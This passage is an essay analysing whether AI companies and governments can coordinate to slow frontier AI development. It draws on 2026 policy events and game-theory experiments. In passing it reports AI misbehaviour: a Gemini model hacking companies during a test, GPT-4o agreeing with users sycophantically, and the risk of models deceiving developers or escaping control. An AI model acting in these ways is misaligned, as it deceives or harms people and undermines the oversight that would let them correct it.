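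The 14-day rule could matter more. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic followed it throughout the automation of AI research, the rule would delay the completion of that automation by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

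These estimates support the claim that a developer can barely reduce the danger by slowing down on its own. But they measure only the delay, and Anthropic's stated aim was to use the time well. If better security stops a thief from copying the next model, or better alignment work finds a fault in it, the benefit could be much larger than that of a three-day delay.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a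 deception on that scale.

The best evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in the filing would expose the company to legal action, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic listed such precautions among the risks to investors because they could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

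A company may be unwilling to wait longer if it trusts its rivals less than itself. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If Anthropic believes that things will go well with a probability of 80% if it builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does, then stopping alone would raise the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%. Even a company that considers a 20% risk appalling would then have reason to continue. But any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason in the same way. If they all do, none will stop, even though at least some must be wrong about being the safest.

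### Why profit might favour caution

A company can want safe products out of self-interest, because customers drop assistants that misbehave. One user, who writes Tech Trenches and codes with AI every day, went back to Claude Opus 4.5 when its successor stopped following instructions, and for most of a year avoided whichever model was newest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after the model began agreeing with almost anything users told it.

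Accidents also bring lawsuits and stricter rules. Boeing's losses on the 737 MAX show how expensive a safety failure can be for an established company. Anthropic learned in June how quickly a government can take its best model off the market. A developer that causes a serious accident could lose its customers and its freedom to operate at the same time. As Shah argued, a large enough disaster would hurt whoever caused it.

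Some precautions benefit a company even if they prevent no accident. Anthropic's model weights and research methods are among its most valuable property, so protecting them from theft protects its lead. Better security was one of the main purposes of the pretraining delay, so part of the apparent sacrifice for the public was also an investment in the business.

Competition for employees may be the strongest commercial pressure on AI companies. Few researchers can build frontier models, and many of them worry about what they are building. If they prefer a careful employer, caution helps a company recruit, and a reckless company may have to pay more for the same people or do without them.

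*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and relies on competition to spread it. This is different from racing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

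Amodei's account of the recruits is self-reported, but other evidence shows developers copying one another's precautions. Anthropic adopted the first safety policy of its kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Some developers have added filters similar to Anthropic's against biological weapons. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter TheZvi. This fits the Chicago model, in which one company's convincing commitment to safety leads its rivals to follow.

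Looser rules can spread in the same way, which was GovAI's worry about the 2026 rewrite. Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a company has more influence over others when it leads but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that this is a poor tradeoff if even the most careful developer's standards are far too low, because Anthropic then pulls its rivals towards superintelligence faster than towards adequate safety.

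According to the Obsolete article, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said in February 2024 that voluntary measures work until developers get close to human-level AI and competitive pressure takes over. Events since then fit that prediction reasonably well. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone, at what it considered a reasonable cost, but then decided that it could not promise to meet the more demanding levels alone. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants Congress to legislate.

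### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may not mean that investors were rewarding caution, because the index provider MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported it would. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, whatever they think of the company.

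One estimate put purchases by index funds at more than $19 billion in the first month after the listing, and another put them at 29% of all the shares Anthropic had sold to the public (Wang, 2026, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*). Both estimates cover several indexes, so only part of the buying would have fallen on 30 November. Still, the timing of that day's gains is consistent with index-fund buying. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, when the delay was already in the headlines, and gained more than that again by the close.

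Joining an index does not always raise a share price. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already dropped below their initial price of $83 and recovered, so a large move on any one day is weak evidence of anything.

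Another reason to doubt that the delay caused the rise is that investors could read about it from 26 October, before they bought shares in the listing. The essay added the 14-day rule, the transfer of staff and a call for legislation. Shareholders may have liked some of these, and may have expected new rules to burden Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic. The price shows at most that any worry about a delay of about six weeks, with current products still on sale, did not outweigh everything else affecting the stock.

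### Which failures the market can punish

Markets are best at correcting failures that happen often and that buyers can trace to the seller. If an assistant deletes a customer's files once in every thousand tasks, a business that gives it hundreds of tasks a day will find out within a week or two and can switch to a competitor. The developer then has a strong incentive to fix the fault, and nobody needs to coordinate.

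Buyers can learn very little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from developers' track records. Suppose two developers offer equally useful assistants, but one has eliminated the risk of a catastrophe and the other runs a risk of one in a thousand each year. After ten years, there is a 99% chance that neither has had a catastrophe. Customers who judge by experience will treat them as equally safe and choose the cheaper or faster assistant, which is likely to come from the developer that spent less on precautions.

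Liability is supposed to correct this, since a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it even if its customers never notice the risk. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. At $10 million a life, the figure Jones used, the whole company could compensate for 150,000 deaths. Its shareholders would lose no more from a disaster that killed a hundred million people than from one that killed 150,000, so the threat of liability would be the same for both. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want to keep liability but consider it insufficient.

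Delay weakens the incentive further. If a model's hidden fault causes harm only after several generations of AI have helped build their successors, the executives who released it may have left and the shareholders who profited may have sold their shares. Courts might also struggle to determine which developer was responsible.

Companies also control much of what buyers learn. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. For four months, customers choosing between Google and its competitors could not take the incident into account.

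Developers take some precautions that ordinary customers would never miss. Hardly anyone chooses an assistant because it refuses to help with biological weapons, and the filters that block such requests sometimes annoy people with legitimate questions. Anthropic built them anyway, and others followed. Reputation, fear of regulation and the convictions of staff can evidently lead a company to guard against a rare disaster when the sacrifice is moderate. The pretraining delay was a larger sacrifice, though it also protected Anthropic's property. Neither example shows that a company would give up its place at the frontier for the same reasons.

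Independent evaluators could reveal hidden risks so that customers, insurers and employees can respond to them. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access like an employee's, which is much more than most industries would volunteer. But the access depends on company policy, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November report before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones. That is a legitimate concern in a race, but it gives developers a reason to withhold the evidence buyers would need to reward the safest of them.

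## Why governments find it hard to hold AI back

A government can change the payoffs for every developer in its territory at once, which no company can do. In the game between two companies, with a 30% chance of disaster, a company gains 1 by racing if its rival paces and 2.1 if its rival races. If the government fined companies slightly more than 2.1 for racing, each would do better by pacing, whatever the other did. Each could then expect 6 instead of 3.5, and neither would pay the fine.

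Few governments have tried strong measures to hold AI back. When President Donald Trump signed an order on frontier AI in June 2026, the United States still had no federal law on how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. Representative Lori Trahan complained about this in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Governments want the growth AI brings, and they compete with one another. AI companies are also better organised than the public that restrictions would protect.

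### Growth and the delay to Europe's AI Act

Restraining AI has costs that a government would notice within months, such as lower investment, falling share prices and weaker tax receipts. The main benefit is preventing a catastrophe, and voters are unlikely to give anyone credit for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

Holding AI back could have large short-term costs in the United States. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that spending on data centres and other AI equipment may reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027. The American economy grows by about 2% in an ordinary year. Companies import much of the equipment, so halting the spending would reduce output by less than 2.5%, but any president would still want to avoid the loss. AI shares fell in September when the heads of the leading developers merely called for a slowdown.

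The European Union has less AI investment to lose, but it worries about falling further behind. Its AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The EU has delayed the requirements for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into other products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for stand-alone systems were due to apply.

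The official reasons are mostly practical. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. Ministers were more open about competitiveness. Marilena Raouna of Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, called the change a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

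Late standards are a problem because companies can't easily meet requirements that are still being written. But the delay to the AI rules was also part of a much wider campaign to simplify EU law. Since February 2025 the European Commission has proposed ten packages to simplify laws on subjects from farming to chemicals, following a report by Mario Draghi on Europe's competitiveness and a call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution". The Commission would probably have wanted lighter AI rules even if the standards had been ready. In the European Parliament, several groups on the right and the liberal Renew group complained that the changes did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

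The delay will also have effects after 2027. A type of system lawfully on sale before the new date can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that the requirements won't cover.

The postponement is only indirect evidence of how Europe would respond to a catastrophic danger. The postponed requirements deal with problems such as bias, poor robustness and lack of transparency. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, cover the most severe risks, and the EU did not postpone them. The amending law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban applied from 2 December 2026. Europe could evidently still act within months against a use of AI that had identifiable victims and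 almost no economic value.

### Rivalry between states

The fine in the two-company game fails if a developer in another country races anyway. The domestic company then earns 1.4 by pacing instead of the 3.5 it could have earned by racing, and the danger is the same. Its government now faces the choice the company originally faced, but no higher authority can fine the other country.

Even a government that cared about all its citizens would leave out most of the harm, because most of the victims would live in other countries. In the example of the AI lawyer, one purchase saves the client $9,900 and imposes an expected loss of $80,000 on the world. Only about $3,400 of that loss falls on the 340 million people in the United States. An American government that counted all of its citizens' losses but no one else's would therefore allow the purchase. It would have reason to forbid such purchases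 only as part of a deal in which other countries did the same.

Trump rejected a coordinated AI slowdown after Dario Amodei called for one on 12 September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. He replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", and said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the fear of AI taking over "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A president concerned only with staying ahead of China might accept a treaty that China could not cheat on, but one who also thinks the danger is imaginary would see little to gain from even a treaty that works.

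Rivalry had already weakened an American rule that spring. A draft order in May would have given federal agencies up to 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. His former AI adviser David Sacks called the shorter review a "game changer" because developers could fit it around their other preparations without delaying a release, according to The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight*.

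China's government also rejected calls to slow down, but did not deny that AI is dangerous. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that rivalry should not dominate AI, and pointed to China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). China's internet regulator has published an updated safety framework that calls for monitoring whether AI could escape human control. But the government treats AI as a source of growth and national power, and Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Mint's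 *AI development pace debate grows*.

Beijing had a specific reason to distrust Amodei's proposal. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. When a proposal to slow down comes with a plan to cut off a government's chips, that government will naturally suspect that the proposal is an attempt to gain an advantage over it.

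As with companies, public statements can't show whether China would join a slowdown that bound America equally or use one to catch up. The first case would be an assurance game, and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much room a lead leaves

America might be able to slow down somewhat without China's agreement. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September that China was too far behind for Amodei's proposal to threaten the West's lead.

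If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a seven-month American lead would last 14 months if American developers worked at half speed, and almost three years if they worked at 80% speed. A smaller slowdown could therefore last longer before China caught up.

Amodei makes a related argument for an international speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. He wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

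The case against slowing down depends on how much a lead matters. If being seven months ahead gives a country only slightly better products and weapons, it can lose a month or two of that lead without much harm. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, those seven months might decide who dominates the world, and a government that believes this won't want to lose any of them. Such rapid improvement is also what most alarms the people who want to slow down, so governments may see the least room for restraint when the danger is greatest.

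The size of America's lead over China is also uncertain, because a Chinese developer could steal an American model or keep its own best model secret. Chip controls make that lead more secure, which makes it easier for America to slow down alone. But they also give China a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, so anyone who wants both options has to decide which matters more.

### Why the industry organises more easily than the public

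The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $10 billion each and be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $340 billion, nearly seven times what the companies would lose. But a $100 million campaign that cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points would save each developer an average of $500 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it. A citizen who gave $100 to an equally effective campaign for the rule would raise their own expected benefit by about five thousandths of a cent.

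The AI industry began spending on this scale in August 2025, with a political committee called Leading the Future. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports candidates of both parties who want one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. The committee raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and had raised more than $140 million in total by April 2026, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*.

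Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation and was running for Congress. A branch of the group spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost his primary in June. Public First Action, a rival committee that supports more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

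Anthropic's donations complicate Olson's account, because the largest funder of the campaign for regulation was a developer that would have to obey the rules. One possible motive, as in the Chicago model, is relief from the pressure to race. Sacks suggested, less flatteringly, that established companies like rules that newer ones struggle to meet. Both motives would lead to the same donation. Without Anthropic's money, Public First Action would have had about $40 million, less than a third of what Leading the Future had raised by April.

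Leading the Future did best in primaries, when few people were paying attention. It concentrated on these races and spent $27.38 million on them, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Most of its candidates in close races lost in the general election on 3 November, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom two industry committees had spent $4.8 million to support. In September, Brockman had withdrawn a planned donation of another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

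The November results don't prove that voters punished the AI industry. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Leading the Future also gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win, and dozens of them did. Donating to likely winners can gain a donor influence over future legislators without changing the result of any race. Bores's defeat may also have discouraged other politicians from proposing AI rules, but there is no record of the bills they decided not to write.

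Companies can also press officials directly. In 2024 India's technology ministry told AI platforms to get government permission before launching "unreliable" systems that were still in testing. It withdrew the instruction two weeks later after the industry objected. In Washington, critics of the May draft order, including Sacks and Elon Musk, appeared for several days to have stopped it. Companies that dislike regulation for other reasons benefit from the argument that it would help China, so it is hard to tell how much of the government's concern about China comes from its own analysis and how much from the industry.

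### What voters want and what American states have done

If governments followed opinion polls, they would regulate AI more. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. A Pew survey that year found about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only about 10% were more excited than concerned. The figures were similar for Republicans and Democrats, which is unusual in American politics. A politician of either party could therefore support regulation without offending their own voters.

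Polls count a mild preference the same as a strong one, and for years few people based their vote on AI, though that may be changing. In a November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But many may have been thinking of jobs or a data centre near their home. A government could satisfy those voters by retraining workers or moving the data centre, without addressing catastrophic risk.

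California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that are aimed more directly at that risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including through a model escaping its developer's control. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing such risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. National security played little part in these laws, which suggests that legislators can act on a general danger.

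But SB 53 requires little that would slow a developer down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. Most of the leading AI developers are in California, which gives the state unusual power over AI but also an unusual amount of investment and tax revenue to lose.

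The federal government may also override state AI laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill would suspend some of them while setting up a federal system, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. One national law could be stronger than a collection of state laws, and companies reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules. But if Congress removed the state laws and then failed to agree on a replacement, developers would have fewer obligations than before.

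### The American release controls of 2026

The strongest evidence that a government can hold AI back comes from the Trump administration, which had promised not to. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

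On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The government cleared the model for general release on 8 July. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product will treat a voluntary request as an order. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The argument is convincing about the two models involved. It is less certain that a lasting system exists, because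 the administration finished its framework in August and declined to publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in October that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered.

The government accepted some risk to America's lead when it imposed these controls. RANE warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. The same objection had delayed the order in May. Rivalry evidently does not prevent every restriction, so it matters what persuaded officials to act.

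### National security and the wider danger

The immediate cause in June was a warning about one product, Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about it with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Besides the weakness in Fable's cyber safeguards, an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Hostility may also have played a part, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over how the armed forces could use its models. But OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government and still had to delay GPT-5.6, so hostility can't be the whole explanation.

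The June order shows more clearly that the danger officials had in mind was hacking. It covers a model only if the director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, decides from a classified test that the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" are above a threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order even if it deceived its developers or could help someone make a biological weapon.

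Officials have several reasons to act sooner on cyberattacks than on loss of control. The government's own networks are a likely target. Intelligence agencies already have the staff to judge the threat, and export law gave the Commerce Department a power it could use within hours. Limiting who may use a model can also help a country compete with its rivals by keeping a powerful tool from them. Limiting how fast the next model improves has none of these advantages.

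American rules on chip exports fit the same pattern. They are probably the most direct restriction any government has placed on AI development, but they restrict a rival's. Trump's administration had earlier loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Dean Ball, his former adviser, found it "baffling" that the same government would then cut off close allies from Anthropic's models. In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely.

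Chip controls show that governments can slow AI development substantially when they want to, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips that few companies can make. A government could also use this dependence on chips to limit developers at home. So far the United States has relied on voluntary promises to limit its own developers, most recently in a September White House accord that created no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

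If officials came to see loss of control as a threat to their own networks, they might act on it as quickly as they did on Fable. But the power they used in June would not be enough, because it stopped foreigners from using two finished models and left Anthropic's American staff free to work on the next one.

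## How certain a danger must be before a group acts together

American officials acted against Fable within days of its release, after Amazon's researchers showed they could get past some of its safeguards. Nobody can yet demonstrate a coming loss of control that clearly. A danger can be obvious in only some respects, and groups cope with some kinds of uncertainty much better than others. This complicates the argument, often made by people who expect coordination to be easy, that companies and governments will act together once the danger is obvious.

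### What makes a danger obvious

Suppose ten farms near the coast pump water from the same underground reserve, and too much pumping would let in seawater and ruin every well. The danger would be fully obvious to the farmers if they met five conditions:

1. They think the wells are likely to turn salty if they go on pumping at the present rate.
2. They know the threshold, which is the water level at which the sea gets in.
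3. They expect to reach that level soon.
4. They agree that pumping is the cause.
5. All of this is common knowledge among them.

The farmers could meet some of these conditions and not others. If they are sure the wells will fail but don't know at what water level, each can hope that one more day's pumping is safe. If they know the level but won't reach it for forty years, some will expect to have sold their farms by then. If they blame a drought, pumping less will seem pointless. And if an expert warns each farmer in a private letter, all ten may be alarmed while each assumes the other nine are not.

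Real dangers are also certain in some respects and uncertain in others. In the 1990s, engineers feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The economist Scott Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, uses this as an example of a danger with a certain threshold and an uncertain impact, since everyone knew the date and the cause but nobody knew how bad the damage would be. Companies and governments repaired their systems and little went wrong, though Barrett notes that we will never know whether the repairs worked or the fears were exaggerated. Coordination was easier than usual because a company that repaired its own computers protected itself whatever others did.

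Governments agreed in 1992 that they should prevent dangerous global warming, but nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. One estimate that Barrett cites puts the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts of carbon dioxide per million parts of air.

### How likely the loss has to be

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how groups respond to different chances of a loss when everyone knows how much money will prevent it. Students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120 by the end, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

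A player who gives €2 a round keeps €20 for certain if the others do the same. If nobody gives anything, each player has €40 and some chance of losing it. The table shows what a player could expect to keep in each case, and how many groups reached the target.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
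| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, keeping the money was the better choice, and at 50% keeping it and giving toward the target were equally good. Only the 90% groups had a clear reason to reach the target, and half of them failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, which simulates the same game, most of Milinski's groups missed by a small margin. Falling just short is worse than not trying, because at a 90% risk a player who had given €18 could then expect to keep only €2.20.

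The 50% break-even point depends on the amounts of money in the game. If missing the target could have cost each player €400 instead of €40, giving €20 would have been worthwhile at any chance of loss above 5%. So a group can have good reason to act on a small chance of disaster if the disaster is bad enough and prevention is cheap.

Barrett thought the 90% groups failed mainly because the players couldn't talk, and noted that a similar experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues had confirmed that communication matters. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the other five groups reached the target without talking.

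*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reports on a similar game in which players had to give an average of 50 units each. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, they gave about 51 when the risk of loss was 90% and about 48 when it was 60%. People evidently give more when a loss is more likely, but a group that gives slightly too little can end up with no protection.

### Why an unknown threshold brings back the prisoner's dilemma

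Barrett's main result is that uncertainty about where the threshold lies harms cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad crossing it would be. He models countries cutting their carbon emissions. Each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, because it slows gradual warming. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. If total cuts fall short of the threshold, a catastrophe costs each country a further X.

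Take Barrett's example of 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, and let X be 500. If every country cuts 30 units, they just avoid the catastrophe, and each ends up with

600 − 30²/2 = 150.

A country that ignored the catastrophe would cut only 1 unit. If one country did that while the others still cut 30 each, the total would be 571 and the catastrophe would happen. The country would end up with

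571 − 1²/2 − 500 = 70.5.

Each country therefore prefers to cut its 30 units if the others cut theirs. But if the others cut only 1 unit each, it can't afford to make up the difference and has no reason to try. The countries are in an assurance game, and a treaty can move them to the better outcome by assuring each that the rest will act.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 590 and 610. To be completely safe, each country must cut 30.5 units. If one country cuts one unit less, it saves 30 in costs and loses 1 in benefits, a net gain of 29. The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to one in 20, which costs the country 25 on average. It therefore does better by cutting less, and so does every other country. If they all reason this way, they keep cutting less until each cuts only one unit and the catastrophe is certain.

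A wider range increases the temptation to cut too little. If the threshold could be anywhere between 500 and 700, a country that cut one unit less than the safe amount would gain 33.5 and suffer only 2.5 in expected damage. The 20 countries together would lose twice as much as that country saved in costs, so they would still want complete safety. The countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma because a small shortfall by one of them no longer guarantees a catastrophe.

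Uncertainty about X, each country's loss from the catastrophe, has no such effect in Barrett's model. If each country might lose either 300 or 700, with equal probability, a country that cares about its average payoff treats this like a certain loss of 500. If everyone knows the threshold, falling short of it by any amount still causes the whole catastrophe.

Knowing the threshold isn't always enough, though. In the example with a threshold of 600, the countries would be better off avoiding any catastrophe that would cost each of them at least 50. But once the others had cut 30 units each, a country would willingly do the same only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5. Between those two values, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma even though they know the threshold exactly.

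When the loss is large enough, a known threshold can also help treaty members punish one who leaves. Barrett illustrates this with Milinski's game at a 90% risk, assuming that players can give any amount and that those who sign an agreement keep to it. Six players agree to give €20 each. If one pulls out, the agreement requires the other five to reduce their total to €84. The player who left can then do no better than to supply the missing €36, keeping €4 instead of the €20 they would have kept by staying. This punishment works because the group knows exactly how much is missing.

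Barrett found that countries could still coordinate despite an uncertain threshold if the loss was enormous, the range of possible thresholds was very narrow and few countries were involved. He told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to nearly zero, which he considered impossible.

### Experiments with an unknown threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Each player also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips,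 so nobody went home in debt.

When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, they could each buy 15 and finish with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each finished with €16. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. A group could still guarantee its safety by buying all 200 chips, which left each player with €30, still much better than doing nothing.

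Before buying chips, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold was uncertain, every group suffered the loss, whether or not it knew how large the loss would be.

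Players who didn't know the threshold proposed buying more chips than players who did, but bought fewer. When they knew how large the loss would be, they proposed an average of 166 chips for the group, pledged a total of about 158, and bought 77. That was below the lowest possible threshold, so an average group got no protection. About a third of the players bought exactly the ten cheap chips. Similarly, Anthropic's 2026 policy kept the precautions the company could manage alone and stopped promising the more demanding ones.

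*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how precisely a group must know the threshold by comparing five ranges for it, all centred on 150 chips. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 it would have paid back, for a net gain of €0.95. If the group would otherwise have been completely safe, withholding the chip also adds some chance of losing €15. The table compares that added loss with what happened in the experiment.

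| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

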